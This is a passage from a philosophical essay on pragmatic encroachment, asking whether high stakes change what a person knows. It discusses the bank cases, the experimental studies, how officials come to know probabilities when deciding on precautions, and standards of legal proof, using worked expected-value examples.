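3. When enough is at stake, a small chance of error can make evidence that was good enough before no longer good enough to rely on.
4. So a person can lack knowledge because of the stakes, although she would have it on the same evidence if less were at stake.

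This argument doesn't depend on anyone's intuition about whether Hannah knows. But someone who rejects premise 1, which philosophers call fallibilism, and holds that knowledge requires probability 1 can accept premise 2 without accepting encroachment, because evidence that good is always good enough to rely on. Fantl and McGrath say they would happily give up encroachment if they knew of an adequate defence of this view of knowledge. They accept encroachment reluctantly, to keep premise 2, which they find attractive.

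Brian Weatherson's example of two tickets makes the connection between knowledge and choice especially clear. A woman has read in the newspaper that the Red Sox won last night. She can have a ticket that pays if the Red Sox won or a ticket that pays if 2 + 2 = 4. Suppose each pays $100 and the newspaper makes it 99 percent likely that the Red Sox won. The tickets are then worth $99 and $100, so she should take the one about arithmetic. The argument is:

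1. Before the offer, she knew that the Red Sox won.
2. If she still knows it, she may rely on it in choosing a ticket.
3. If she may rely on it, she may take either ticket, since both will pay $100.
4. She may not take the Red Sox ticket.
5. So she no longer knows that the Red Sox won.

Philosophers who think knowledge is sometimes not enough for action deny premise 2. Someone who gives everything she knows probability 1 can deny premise 4, since both tickets are then worth exactly $100. This is hard to believe, because the ticket about arithmetic can't lose and costs no more.

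Little is at stake in this example, since choosing the wrong ticket costs her a dollar on average. She loses her knowledge because the alternative is a sure thing, which suggests that the available options matter as well as the size of the loss. This fits Fantl and McGrath's rejection of the slogan, but it also makes knowledge very easy to lose. If someone offered her the same choice about her own address or her sister's name, she would briefly stop knowing those too.

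Charity Anderson and John Hawthorne have collected cases in which practical changes seem to *give* people knowledge. Jones has an important check to deposit and doesn't know whether the bank is open on Saturday. Then he learns that waiting in line on Friday would make him miss his son's birthday party. If missing it is bad enough, he should now wait until Saturday even though the bank may be closed, so his evidence has become practically adequate. But it would be bizarre if learning about the party gave him knowledge of the bank's opening hours.

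Fantl and McGrath answer that Jones still can't rely on the bank being open. He couldn't sensibly say, "The party is on Friday, so I can assume the bank is open on Saturday." The party only gives him a good reason to take the risk. If knowing a claim requires evidence good enough for him to use the claim as a reason, the party doesn't give him knowledge.

Fantl and McGrath admit that other cases remain awkward. If Hannah learns that she doesn't need the money until next Thursday, she apparently regains her knowledge without learning anything about the bank. They reply that purists face a similar problem. Suppose a voter knows that a politician is honest, then sees hacked emails that suggest otherwise, and then learns that the emails were forged. It may seem too quick for the voter to regain her knowledge immediately, but they think purists should accept that she does. The comparison helps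 only up to a point, because the forgery is relevant to whether the politician is honest, while the date of Hannah's bill has nothing to do with when the bank opens.

### Knowing something without being entitled to rely on it

The simplest way to avoid encroachment is to deny that knowledge is always enough for action. *How to act on what you know* (Heil 2024) discusses at length a case from the philosopher Baron Reed, in which someone takes part in a study of stress and memory. She gets a jellybean for each correct answer about Roman history and an extremely painful electric shock for each wrong one, but nothing happens if she stays silent. The first question is when Julius Caesar was born. She is confident, though not certain, that it was in 100 BC, and Reed stipulates that she knows it. Still, it seems clear that she should stay silent.

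Heil counts the jellybean as 1 unit and the shock as −1,000. If her knowledge gives the answer probability 1, answering is worth 1 unit and she should answer. If the probability is 0.9, answering is worth

0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1,000) = −99.1.

She would need a probability above 99.9 percent before answering was worthwhile, and few people know the dates of Roman history that well.

Jessica Brown gives an example that sounds more like ordinary talk. A surgeon who saw a patient that morning checks the records before removing a kidney. A student asks whether the surgeon even knows which kidney it is. A nurse replies that of course she knows, but that she shouldn't operate without checking, because it would be terrible to remove the wrong one. Jennifer Lackey describes experts who know something only because someone else told them, such as a doctor who has only a colleague's word for a diagnosis.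 The doctor may know what is wrong with the patient, but ought to look into it before acting.

Mona Simion also holds that higher stakes don't change whether someone knows, but she thinks knowledge still meets the epistemic standard. On her view, when the stakes rise, people have practical reasons to check further, and these can override what the epistemic standard alone would permit. The surgeon's knowledge would then meet that standard, but she would still need to read the records for practical reasons.

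These philosophers can explain why people check things they already know, which is hard for a defender of encroachment. If the surgeon doesn't know which kidney is diseased, the nurse's reply is false, though it sounds fine. But it would be strange for Hannah to say "I know the bank will be open, but I can't count on it", which is a problem for their view. Someone who denies that knowledge is enough also has to say what else a person needs, and an obvious answer is a high enough probability given what she stands to lose. In that case, difficult decisions depend mainly on the probability and very little on knowing the plain fact.

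### Knowing that one knows

Timothy Williamson and Moritz Schulz keep the connection between knowledge and action but make it stricter when more is at stake. They propose that a person can rely on what she knows in a minor choice, but only on what she knows that she knows in a more serious one. At still higher stakes, she may need a further level of knowledge. Knowing that one knows usually requires a larger margin for error than knowing does. A person who barely remembers a date may know it, but she could easily have failed to know it, so she doesn't know that she knows it.

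The person in the jellybean study can then know when Caesar was born and still be right to stay silent. She probably doesn't know that she knows it, so she has to allow for the chance that she is wrong, and the shock is bad enough for that chance to justify staying silent.

Critics ask why reflecting on one's own knowledge should help. If Hannah's memory of the bank is reliable enough for her to know that she knows, she could rely on the memory directly. Thinking about whether she knows doesn't make her memory more reliable. Schulz later required stronger knowledge instead, where knowledge is stronger the less easily the belief could have been false.

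Heil argues that both versions are too indiscriminate. In his example, Ronda is going camping with her daughter. She packed 100 things last night when she was tired, and she barely knows that she packed each one. This morning, fully awake, she turned on the machine that feeds the cat. She can go to a beautiful site several hours' walk away or a duller one near home. The cat will die if they go far away and the machine is off, so the stakes are high and she has to judge everything by a strict standard, even whether she packed the coffee. Heil supposes that by this standard each item is 70 percent likely to be in the bag and the machine is 99 percent likely to be on.

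| | Distant site | Near site |
|---|---|---|
| Value of each item if packed | 15 | 10 |
| Value of each item if missing | −20 | −5 |
| Value if the machine is off | −5,000 | 0 |
| Expected value by the strict standard | 400 | 550 |
| Expected value if she treats all the items as packed | 1,450 | 1,000 |

Under the strict standard, she should choose the near site. Heil finds this implausible because only the machine matters enough to need such care, and that is no reason to take the same care with everything else.

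Heil says the exact probabilities matter little, but the 70 percent figure is important. If each item were more than 77.5 percent likely to be in the bag, the distant site would be the better choice even by the strict standard. At 70 percent she should expect about 30 things to be missing, which would be a fairly good reason to camp near home. The example is therefore less decisive than it looks, though the general complaint still holds because other figures could produce the same result.

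Heil favours the view that stakes change how people may rely on what they know. Someone watering plants can read a moisture gauge and treat the reading as certain. A pilot landing an old plane in fog also relies on her altimeter, but she watches for signs of a fault and keeps a backup on her phone. Heil calls her reliance fallible. A person who relies fallibly on a claim gives it a weight equal to the probability that she knows it, and gives the remaining weight to the possibility that it is false. If she gives a weight of 0.9 to the claim that Caesar was born in 100 BC, answering is again worth −99.1, so she stays silent even though she still knows the date.

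The probability that she knows the date comes, on Heil's account, from more basic things she knows, such as that she has occasionally misremembered dates. One could ask why she shouldn't use such probabilities directly and ignore whether she knows. Heil replies that knowledge determines which claims she may treat as certain when little is at stake. Knowledge therefore matters in small choices, though in large ones the numbers are the same as if she had considered only the probabilities.

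Heil also sets out an alternative that combines ideas from Elizabeth Jackson and Moss. On this view, people may rely on the plain facts they know when little is at stake, but when much is at stake they should rely on their credences, which must amount to knowledge. Heil thinks this is less flexible and more demanding than his own proposal. It also brings back the probabilistic knowledge norm for high-stakes choices, where an official is likely to need it.

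### Pancakes and crepes

DeRose used the bank cases to support contextualism, the view that "knows" expresses a stricter relation in some conversations than in others. On this view, Hannah can truly say "I know" when little is at stake, because the standard for "know" is low, and "I don't know" when the bill is due, because the standard is higher. She can say both without contradicting herself, just as someone can call a child tall in a classroom and not tall on a basketball court.

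This deals easily with the phone call to Bill. Hannah is speaking, so her high standard applies, and Bill doesn't meet it. Bill could still truly say that he knows, because his own lower standard would apply when he speaks. In *From SSI to contextualism*, Langford finds the existing defences of encroachment against such cases unsatisfactory.

According to Blome-Tillmann, a contextualist also can't accept the premise, in the argument about action, that knowledge is good enough for anyone to rely on. Whoever states the premise uses "knowledge" by the standard of her own conversation. If that conversation is a relaxed seminar, the premise implies that a surgeon may operate on a claim that meets only the seminar's standard. A contextualist can say instead that a person may rely on a claim if *she* could truly say "I know it" in her own situation. But this premise implies only that stakes affect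 whether she could truly say so, which they might do by changing what she knows or what "know" means. So the argument supports encroachment only for someone who already has reason to reject contextualism.

Gao counts Moss's 2018 book as a defence of encroachment on probabilistic knowledge, but Moss has since compared "knows" to "smooth". A cook making pancakes can truly call a batter smooth even if it has a few small lumps. If she decides to make crepes instead, she can truly say that the same batter isn't smooth. Her new plan raises the standard for counting as smooth without changing the batter. Likewise, raising the stakes can make it true to say that Hannah "doesn't know" without changing how she is related to the facts about the bank.

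Moss thinks it matters little in practice whether encroachment is strictly true. The cook in the comparison needs to find out whether the batter is smooth enough for crepes, and she should keep stirring if it isn't. It makes no difference to her whether the batter has stopped being smooth or the word "smooth" now has a stricter meaning. Similarly, Hannah should wait in line on either theory. The theories still differ about what to say of people in other situations, such as Bill, and about which standard an adviser should use when she reports to someone with more at stake than she has.

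Moss gives a related account of belief in *Full Belief and Loose Speech* (2019). Strictly speaking, to believe something fully is to be certain of it, but people often speak loosely, as when they say it is three o'clock at two minutes past. So if Hannah is 98 percent confident that the bank will be open, someone can say she believes this when the difference between 98 percent confidence and certainty doesn't matter, and refuse to say so when it does, even if her confidence stays the same.

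| View | Does Hannah know when the stakes are high? | May she rely on the bank's being open? |
|---|---|---|
| Encroachment | No | No |
| Brown, Lackey and Reed | Yes | No |
| Williamson and Schulz | Yes | Only if her knowledge is secure enough |
| Heil | Yes | Yes, while allowing for the chance that she is wrong |
| Contextualism | She can't truly say "I know", though Bill could truly say that she does | No |

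### Asking people who are not philosophers

Philosophers on several sides have assumed that ordinary speakers share their reactions to the bank cases. Experimenters have tested this since about 2010, mostly by giving people versions of a story in which the evidence stays the same but the stakes are high or low.

*Nothing at Stake in Knowledge*, by Rose, Machery and colleagues, reports the largest early test. The researchers recruited 4,504 people at 19 sites in 15 countries and gave each person one version of the bank case, in English or one of 14 translations. In both versions, Bob's wife warns him that many banks close on Saturdays, Bob answers that he knows this one will be open, and it will be. Only the importance of the deposit varies, so the comparison is cleaner than DeRose's original pair. The researchers first asked how important the deposit was and dropped the 22 percent of people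 who answered incorrectly. Of the remaining 3,530, 85 percent said that Bob's claim to know was true when the stakes were low, and 82 percent said so when the stakes were high. The three-point difference is probably not due to chance alone in a sample this large, but it is tiny.

People might agree with Bob only because they imagine the scene from his point of view. Rose and colleagues therefore also asked whether Bob knew or only thought he knew, and concluded that even this stricter question reveals no substantial effect of stakes.

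Chandra Sripada and Jason Stanley did find an effect in a study of this type in 2012, but it has not held up well. Francis, Beaman and Hansen (2019) repeated the experiment after registering their plan in advance. They found no effect in the stories where Sripada and Stanley had found one, but found one in a story where the original study had not. They concluded that these effects are "hard to find and, if found, are small".

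Ángel Pinillos instead asked people how many times a student, Peter, would have to proofread his paper before he *knew* that it had no typos. People named a higher number when more depended on the paper. Later studies have found the same pattern fairly consistently. Porter and colleagues (2024), in *A puzzle about knowledge ascriptions*, used both methods with 17 populations in 11 countries. Stakes made no difference when people judged whether someone with fixed evidence knew, but they did when people said how much evidence the person needed in order to know.

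Pinillos's question may not be about knowledge. Wesley Buckwalter and Jonathan Schaffer replaced "knows" with other verbs, such as "believes", and stakes had much the same effect. But Peter doesn't have to proofread a paper five times to believe that it has no typos. People may instead be saying how many times he *ought* to proofread it, which depends on the stakes. Porter and colleagues' results also suggest that people's opinions about how much evidence knowledge requires don't match how they use the word "know".

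A newer method is to see whether people take back a claim to know something. In *Much at stake in knowledge*, Dinges and Zakkou (2021) asked participants to imagine telling someone that they knew the bank would be open. Participants then learned nothing new, learned that a lot depended on it, or received evidence that the bank would be closed. They then said whether they stood by their claim. In *The Stakes Effect*, Shurakov reports what share of participants took back their claim, both in this story and in one about typos.

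| Story | Nothing new | Higher stakes | Evidence against the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank | 9.8% | 48% | 96.1% |
| Typos | 5.9% | 24% | 58% |

These effects are much larger than any from the earlier method. In 2025 Shurakov repeated the bank experiment with 922 recruits from the United States and Britain, and analysed 100 valid responses in each of six groups. Half the groups considered their own claim to know, and half considered a claim they had made about a colleague, Peter. Raising the stakes made people more likely to withdraw either claim. The effect remained in a second experiment, in which Shurakov first asked whether participants agreed with the claim to know, since people who never accepted it can't really take it back.

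The result about Peter is awkward for Stanley's form of encroachment, because the new stakes were the participant's, not Peter's. If only Peter's stakes affect what he knows, the participants had no reason to change their minds about him. A contextualist would expect this change. But a simpler explanation is that people become reluctant to vouch for a claim when others might suffer if it is wrong. They can decline to stand by it without thinking it was false. Shurakov's extra question shows that participants accepted the claim at first, but it doesn't show what they meant by withdrawing it.

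Written stories may also be a poor test of what people say when they have something to lose. Jackson, in *Are Knowledge Ascriptions Sensitive to Social Context?*, suggests that people's judgements depend on how psychologically distant a situation feels, so a fictional character's unpaid bill should have little effect on them. This could explain why imagining oneself making the claim produces larger effects than reading about Bob. It also makes the small effect in Rose and colleagues' study weaker evidence against the idea that people use "know" more strictly when their own money is at risk.

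These experiments bear most directly on the argument from cases, because its second premise depends on what people would say about Hannah. If 82 percent of people say that Bob knows even when the stakes are high, a philosopher can't treat the opposite reaction as common sense. The argument about action doesn't depend on people having that opposite reaction. A defender of encroachment can say that the 82 percent are mistaken about Bob because they overlook a connection between knowing and relying that they would otherwise accept. To test that reply, researchers would have to ask the same people whether Bob may skip the line. If most of them said that he knows but should wait anyway, they would be agreeing with the nurse in Brown's example.

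## Whether high stakes make a probability harder to know

The bank cases concern knowledge of a plain fact, whether the bank will be open. An official deciding on a precaution needs to know a probability, and the usual arguments for pragmatic encroachment work differently for knowledge of probabilities.

### Same evidence, different stakes

Suppose a district official and a national official read the same file about a possible catastrophe, reason in the same way, and both end up about 20 percent confident that it will happen. The district official is deciding for a small area and the national official for a whole country. If pragmatic encroachment holds for probabilities, the district official could know that the catastrophe is at least 10 percent likely while the national official doesn't, just because the national official has more at stake.

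This thesis is easy to confuse with two other claims about stakes. One is that stakes can change which probability a person has to know. If the precaution became more expensive, an official might have to know that the catastrophe was at least 50 percent likely before ordering the precaution. Hardly anyone disputes this, since it follows from how people calculate a break-even probability. The other claim is that stakes change how confident a person is, or ought to be. If that happened here, the officials would no longer have the same credence, and it would be unsurprising if only one of them had knowledge.

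| Claim | What stays the same | What the stakes change |
|---|---|---|
| Encroachment on probabilistic knowledge | The evidence and the credence | Whether the person knows that the event is at least 10% likely |
| Moving break-even point | The evidence, the credence and what the person knows | Which probability claim settles the choice |
| Stake-dependent credence | The evidence | How confident the person is, or should be |

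### Barry and the genie

In *Epistemology Formalized* (2013), Moss avoids encroachment by appealing only to the way the break-even probability changes with the stakes. Barry knows that it is at least 0.8 likely that Beth is outside, which is enough for him to go downstairs. A genie then offers him a bet that is worth taking only if the probability is at least 0.9999. (A bet that wins 1 unit if Beth is outside and loses 9,999 if she isn't would break even at that probability.) Barry should refuse, but he still knows that the probability is at least 0.8. He should refuse because he doesn't know that it is at least 0.9999, and he didn't know that before the offer either.

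The same explanation works for Hannah. If waiting in line is a loss of 1 unit for her and missing the deposit is a loss of 10, she should drive home as long as the bank is more than 90 percent likely to be open on Saturday. If missing the deposit is a loss of 1,000 units, the bank has to be more than 99.9 percent likely to be open. Suppose she knows only that it is at least 95 percent likely. That is enough for her to drive home in the low-stakes case but not in the high-stakes one, even though she knows the same thing in both.

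It also works for Weatherson's two tickets. To be indifferent between them, the woman would have to know that the Red Sox were 100 percent likely to have won, and she couldn't know that from reading her newspaper. So we don't need to suppose that the offer of a free ticket made her stop knowing the score.

Moss's explanation therefore keeps knowledge and action closely connected without letting stakes affect what anyone knows, but it doesn't refute encroachment. The genie's offer may also have stopped Barry from knowing that Beth was at least 0.8 likely to be outside. We can't tell from the example, because 0.8 would be far too low for the genie's bet anyway. Moss's position has also changed. In the 2018 book, the stakes affect what a prospective parent knows about probabilities, but a 2024 paper is titled *How to Do Without Encroachment*.

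### When a larger loss makes the required claim weaker

Barry and Hannah both rely on things turning out well, so the more they could lose, the higher the probability of a good outcome they need. But a precaution is justified at a lower probability of harm when the possible loss is greater. If the official's precaution still costs 5 units and halves the risk, its break-even probability is 5 / (0.5 × L), which falls as the loss L rises.

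| Loss from the catastrophe | Break-even probability | What an official who knows only "2 to 50 percent" should do |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50% | Refuse the precaution (a tie at exactly 50%) |
| 100 | 10% | Her knowledge doesn't settle it |
| 1,000 | 1% | Order the precaution |

When the loss rises from 100 to 1,000 units, the official needs to know only that the catastrophe is at least 1 percent likely, rather than at least 10 percent, and she already knew that. A colleague who wants to refuse the precaution now needs to know that the probability is below 1 percent, when before he needed to know only that it was below 10 percent.

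A philosopher who accepts encroachment might reply that even "at least 1 percent" becomes harder to know when the loss is 1,000 units. But the stakes of relying on a judgement are what a person loses if the judgement is wrong. If the official orders the precaution and the catastrophe is less than 1 percent likely, she wastes at most 5 units, which is no more than she could have wasted before. If her colleague refuses it and the catastrophe is really 20 percent likely, he gives up

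0.2 × 0.5 × 1,000 − 5 = 95 units

on average. When the loss was only 100 units, the same mistake would have cost him 5. So if stakes do make probabilities harder to know, a larger loss should mainly make it harder to know that the risk is *low* enough to ignore. People sometimes say that a warning about an enormous disaster needs unusually strong evidence before anyone pays for a precaution. Encroachment gives them no support when the cost of the precaution stays the same.

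### Multiplying everything by a thousand

To test encroachment on its own, one has to raise the stakes without moving the break-even probability. Suppose the district official's precaution costs 5 units and the catastrophe would cost the district 100. For the national official, both figures are a thousand times larger. Each precaution removes half the risk, so if p is the probability of catastrophe, the net gains are

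- district: 50p − 5
- nation: 50,000p − 5,000

Both are positive whenever p is above 10 percent. At 20 percent, the district gains 5 units on average and the nation 5,000, so expected utility theory favours both precautions. (If the units measured only money, the national official might have reason to be more cautious, because one very large loss can hurt more than a thousand small ones.)

A mistake is now much more expensive, however. If the catastrophe is really only 2 percent likely, ordering the precaution loses the district 4 units on average but loses the nation 4,000. The argument for encroachment from the bank cases can be adapted to this choice:

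1. An official can know that the catastrophe is at least 10 percent likely even though there is a small chance that she has misjudged her evidence.
2. If she knows this, she may rely on it.
3. When enough is at stake, the small chance of a misjudgement means that she may not rely on it.
4. So the stakes alone can stop her from knowing it.

Premise 3 is harder to defend here than it was for Hannah. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance that the officials have misread the file, which in that case supports a probability of only 2 percent. Allowing for this, the probability of catastrophe is

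0.95 × 0.20 + 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.191.

The precaution then gains 4.55 units for the district and 4,550 for the nation. Both officials should order it, as they should if they were certain they had read the file correctly. The chance of error changed which option was better for Hannah once the bill was due, but it doesn't change which is better for either official, however large the numbers get.

The argument is stronger if the officials can check for mistakes. Suppose a second reading of the file would take no time, cost 2 units and reveal any mistake. If it revealed one, the district official would skip the precaution and be 4 units better off. The chance of this is only 5 percent, so the second reading is worth 0.05 × 4 = 0.2 units to her, which is less than it costs, and she shouldn't do it. The national official should, because it is worth 200 units to that official.

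If the national official were certain that the catastrophe was at least 10 percent likely, she would not need a second reading. Her uncertainty about the probability therefore affects what she should do, whereas the district official's doesn't. By the standard Fantl and McGrath used in their early work, only the district official's evidence is practically adequate. If knowledge requires practically adequate evidence, only the district official knows that the catastrophe is at least 10 percent likely.

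This is probably the best case for encroachment on probabilistic knowledge, but it depends on the price of checking. If the second reading also cost a thousand times more, 2,000 units, the national official shouldn't pay for it, and she would apparently know the probability again. Fantl and McGrath accept that a person's options can affect what she knows, but it would be strange if a reviewer's fee affected whether an official knows how likely a catastrophe is.

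### Other explanations of the national official's caution

A Bayesian can object that encroachment counts the stakes twice. The national official's calculation already includes the loss of 100,000 units. If the size of that loss also determines whether she may use the probability, she could lose her reason for a choice that the calculation supports.

A defender can answer that the stakes matter in two ways. A pharmacist considers how dangerous a drug is when choosing the dose, and also checks the scales more carefully for a dangerous drug. That is fair, but the value of checking can go into the calculation too, which is how the second reading came to be worth 200 units. Under ordinary expected utility theory, higher stakes already justify more care, and it is hard to see what a loss of knowledge would add.

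If the national official can't check, losing her knowledge would mean she could no longer give "at least 10 percent" as her reason for ordering the precaution. But she wouldn't have learned that the probability was below 10 percent, and refusing would expose the country to a loss of 100,000 units on weaker grounds. If she could still claim to know only that the probability was between 2 and 50 percent, she should order the precaution anyway under both maximin and minimax regret.

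Purists think that the national official knows the probability but should check it again because the stakes are high, as Brown's surgeon checks the records before removing a kidney. Their view is especially plausible if one official has to make both decisions on the same morning. If the national decision stopped her from knowing that the catastrophe is at least 10 percent likely, she wouldn't be permitted to rely on this for the district decision either, even though a mistake there would do no more harm than before. A defender of encroachment could say that she knows it for one decision and not for the other, but people don't ordinarily talk about knowledge in that way. Purists still have to explain why someone who knows a probability may not simply act on it. In this case, they can say that she may, but that checking first is even better.

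On a contextualist view, the official can correctly say "I know it's at least 10 percent likely" in the district meeting and "I don't know that" in the national one, because "know" expresses a stricter relation in the national meeting. This fits what people might say, and it doesn't change her reasons for paying for the second reading.

Alternatively, the national official may need a more secure kind of knowledge. Schulz (2021), in *Practical reasoning and degrees of outright belief*, describes Ada, who believes that her ID is in her purse and that she is well. She relies on both beliefs when she goes to a local bar. Before going to the airport, she checks her purse again but still relies on her belief that she is well. Schulz assumes that her beliefs are the same on both occasions and that one is stronger than the other. On his account, people need stronger beliefs to act on when more is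 at stake, and stronger beliefs must meet a higher standard than ordinary knowledge. He intends this to cover beliefs about probability, such as the belief that it will probably rain.

Suppose, using made-up numbers, that the officials' evidence supports a probability of exactly 20 percent but could easily have supported a figure up to 5 points higher or lower. If a person knows a claim only when it would have been true in all of those cases, the officials know that the catastrophe is at least 15 percent likely. To know that they know a claim, they need another 5 points of room for error.

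| What the stakes require | Strongest claim the officials may rely on | Does it settle a choice with a break-even probability of 10%? |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | At least 15% likely | Yes |
| Knowing that one knows | At least 10% likely | Yes (a tie at exactly 10%) |
| A third level of knowledge | At least 5% likely | No |

Schulz's own requirement of stronger knowledge could here mean leaving room for an error of 5, 10 or 15 points. That would give the same results without requiring the officials to think about their own knowledge. Under either proposal, the national official knows everything that the district official knows but is allowed to use less of it. The practical effect is similar to that of Hill's model, in which the range of probabilities grows with the stakes.

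Timothy Williamson also uses the difference between knowing and knowing that one knows to explain why people deny that Hannah knows. He thinks they notice that she doesn't know that she knows and mistake this for not knowing. Gao thinks this explanation fails, and that someone who denies encroachment would do better to give up the rule that people must know what they rely on.

### Confidence that changes with the stakes

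So far the two officials have been equally confident. Some philosophers think stakes affect knowledge only indirectly, by affecting what people believe. Gao's *Credal Pragmatism* distinguishes two ways this could happen. According to threshold pragmatism, higher stakes raise the level of confidence needed for belief. Hannah might be 98 percent confident in both of her cases, while the level she needs rises from 95 to 99 percent. According to credal pragmatism, which Gao defends, the level stays at 95 percent and Hannah's confidence falls, perhaps to 90 percent. On both views, she no longer believes the bank will be open, so she doesn't know it, even if stakes affect knowledge in no other way.

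In an earlier thesis, Gao separates two kinds of belief. One depends on how confident Hannah is at the moment, and the other, which is more lasting, depends on how confident she would be in normal circumstances. She could lose the first kind when the bill comes due and keep the second, which may be why people are torn about whether she knows.

Confidence could fall like this because people with more to lose think of more ways they could be wrong. The national official might remember that measuring instruments sometimes fail, while the district official never considers it. Gao calls someone whose credences respond to stakes in this way "adaptively rational". Nobody has time to think about every remote possibility, so it makes sense to save the effort for important choices. This is a plausible defence of how people with limited time should think, but a less plausible account of what the evidence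 supports, because the size of a loss is no evidence about whether it will occur.

The opposing principle is that rational belief does not vary with the stakes. Armendt (2007), in *Stake-Invariant Belief*, observes that many people hold this principle, often implicitly, and that it is part of the model of credence from Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti, two founders of the subjective theory of probability. For Ramsey, a person with a definite degree of belief is willing to bet at the same odds for any stake, provided the stakes are measured in what the person ultimately values.

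Someone who breaks this principle may be open to exploitation. Suppose a woman is 20 percent confident of rain when $1 depends on it but only 10 percent confident when $1,000 does. She would pay 20 cents for a bet that returns $1 if it rains, so a bookmaker sells her a thousand of them for $200. The bookmaker then pays her $100 for a single bet that returns $1,000 if it rains, which she is also willing to sell at that price. The payouts cancel out whether or not it rains, so she loses $100.

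She could avoid this by noticing that a thousand small bets on rain amount to one large one. After buying a few hundred, she would have a lot at stake and would stop paying 20 cents. The argument works only if she values a package of bets at the sum of what each is worth to her separately, and Armendt notes that critics of the subjective theory challenge this assumption. So the example shows that someone with stake-dependent credences can't safely evaluate her choices one at a time, but it doesn't prove that such credences are irrational.

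Stake-dependent credences also raise a worse double-counting problem than encroachment does. Suppose a precaution costs 30 units and would halve the risk of losing 1,000, so that the break-even probability is 6 percent. If the evidence supports 5 percent, the precaution saves 25 units on average and isn't worth buying. But if the official's credence rises to 8 percent because she could lose 1,000 units, the precaution appears to save 40 units on average. She then buys it because she has counted the size of the loss twice, first in the loss itself and again in its probability.

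It is also unclear which way the national official's credence should move. When Hannah becomes less confident that the bank will be open, she becomes equally more confident that it will be closed. This makes her more careful, because only one of her possible mistakes is serious. For the national official, wasting 5,000 units on the precaution and leaving the country exposed are both serious mistakes. Lowering her credence in catastrophe makes the first mistake less likely and the second more likely. She seems to need less confidence both that the catastrophe will happen and that it won't, and a single credence can't represent that.

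According to *Deliberation and pragmatic belief*, a belief that is sensitive to stakes could correspond to several fair betting prices instead of one, and what the person takes to be at stake could determine which price applies. The national official might price a bet on catastrophe at 10 cents on the dollar in one choice and 20 cents in another without changing her mind about anything. In *Pragmatic interests and imprecise belief*, Armendt asks whether someone could hold a belief more strongly in one setting than in another while staying in the same state of belief. If so, the officials could have the same state of belief and still use different probabilities.

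Schulz suggests another way for the probability used in a decision to change. Someone who fully relies on a claim gives it probability 1 for that decision. When more is at stake, she may stop relying on the claim and give it a lower probability. Suppose both officials believe that the instruments behind their file work properly, in which case the catastrophe is 20 percent likely. The district official takes this for granted and uses 20 percent. The national official allows a 10 percent chance that the instruments are faulty, in which case she thinks the catastrophe is only 5 percent likely. She uses

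0.9 × 0.20 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.185.

Her probability has fallen by only one and a half points, and she should still order the precaution. This avoids the objection about direction, because her probability changed in response to a specific possibility that the district official ignored, and that possibility could raise the probability as easily as lower it. But this looks more like encroachment on the evidence than a change in how likely the catastrophe is, since the same reports count as settled facts for only one of the two officials.

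*When Do I Get My Money?* proposes, more radically, that the probability the evidence supports can itself vary with the size of a bet. On this theory, evidence makes a claim certain if it is good enough to settle a bet on that claim. A newspaper might settle a $1 bet on last night's baseball game, while people who had bet $1 million might insist on the league's own records. The newspaper would then make the result certain for the small bet but not for the large one. This theory is harder to apply to the claim that a catastrophe is at least 10 percent likely than to baseball scores, where everyone agrees on what would settle the bet. Neither a catastrophe nor a decade without one would settle a bet on that probability, so it isn't obvious what would make the claim certain at any stakes.

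### Proof in court

Courts regularly face this kind of choice, since a jury can't be certain that a defendant is guilty, and a wrongful conviction can lead to anything from a small fine to life in prison. Moss treats legal proof as knowledge of a probability above some threshold. In a civil case, the claimant usually has to show that her claim is more likely true than not, so on Moss's account the court must *know* that it is more than 50 percent likely. A criminal conviction requires a much higher threshold. In either case, a high enough level of confidence doesn't amount to proof without this knowledge, even if the evidence justifies the confidence.

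Moss's account helps with a familiar puzzle about statistics. Suppose 1,000 people watched a match but only 400 of them paid, and the organisers sue one spectator, chosen at random, for not paying. There is a 60 percent chance that he didn't pay. If a probability above 50 percent were all that mattered, the court should find him liable, and it could do the same to every other spectator, including the 400 who paid. On this account, a credence of 0.6 based on statistics about a crowd may be justified, but it isn't knowledge, because nothing rules out that he is one of those who paid.

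Many people also think that evidence good enough for a fine may not be good enough for a long prison sentence. Encroachment offers an explanation, which is that jurors need stronger evidence to know that the probability of guilt is above the threshold when a wrongful conviction would be much worse. Moss connects encroachment to legal proof in *Pragmatic Encroachment and Legal Proof* (2021), and a review in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, discusses Moss's points about how stakes affect a standard of proof.

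High stakes may instead move the threshold for acting without making the probability harder to know. Suppose convicting an innocent person is ten times as bad as acquitting a guilty one. A jury that wants to do the least harm on average should then convict if the probability of guilt is above 10/11, or about 91 percent. If a heavier sentence makes the wrongful conviction 99 times as bad, the threshold rises to 99 percent. Jurors who know only that guilt is at least 95 percent likely could convict in the first case but not in the second, even though they would know the same thing in both, and Barry is in the same position when he meets the genie.

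Encroachment has something extra to explain only if both mistakes become worse in the same proportion. This might be roughly true when we move from theft to murder, since wrongly imprisoning someone for life is worse than wrongly fining him, and letting a murderer go free is worse than letting a thief go free. The threshold would then stay near 91 percent. If jurors should still demand more evidence in the murder trial, a fixed threshold can't be the whole explanation. I suspect few people have a firm view about such a balanced case, so the common opinion about heavy sentences gives encroachment only weak support.

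It is also unclear whose stakes would matter. On Stanley's version of encroachment, a person's knowledge depends on that person's own stakes, but it is the defendant who may go to prison. The sentence would therefore have to count among the jurors' own stakes. A defender can say that it does, because the jurors are responsible for what happens to the defendant. But in many courts, jurors don't learn what the sentence would be. If the evidence they need depends on the sentence, they can't tell whether they have enough.

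Another difficulty is that nobody can know something false. Jotwell points out that if proof requires knowing that the defendant is guilty, no innocent person who is convicted was ever proven guilty, however strong the evidence. Moss largely accepts this and argues that it isn't a serious problem. Requiring the jury to know only a probability helps on Hawthorne and Stanley's version, since the evidence may have made guilt 95 percent likely even though the defendant was innocent. It helps less on Moss's own version. Someone who later learns that the defendant was innocent will not agree that guilt was 95 percent likely, and so will not say that the jury knew this. The omniscient friend in Smartt's Amsterdam example is in the same position.

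Moss's treatment of statistics depends on what she calls the rule of consideration, a duty to keep possible exceptions in mind. The court has to consider that the spectator may have paid, and because its evidence can't rule this out, it doesn't know that he probably didn't. Critics doubt the rule, and without it Moss would need another reason why this possibility prevents knowledge. The rule seems most convincing when the statistics concern a person's race or sex. It is less convincing when a passer-by sues the company that owns 60 percent of a town's buses over damage done by an unidentified bus. Many people are just as reluctant to hold the company liable, but it would be odd to explain this by a duty to respect the company as an individual.

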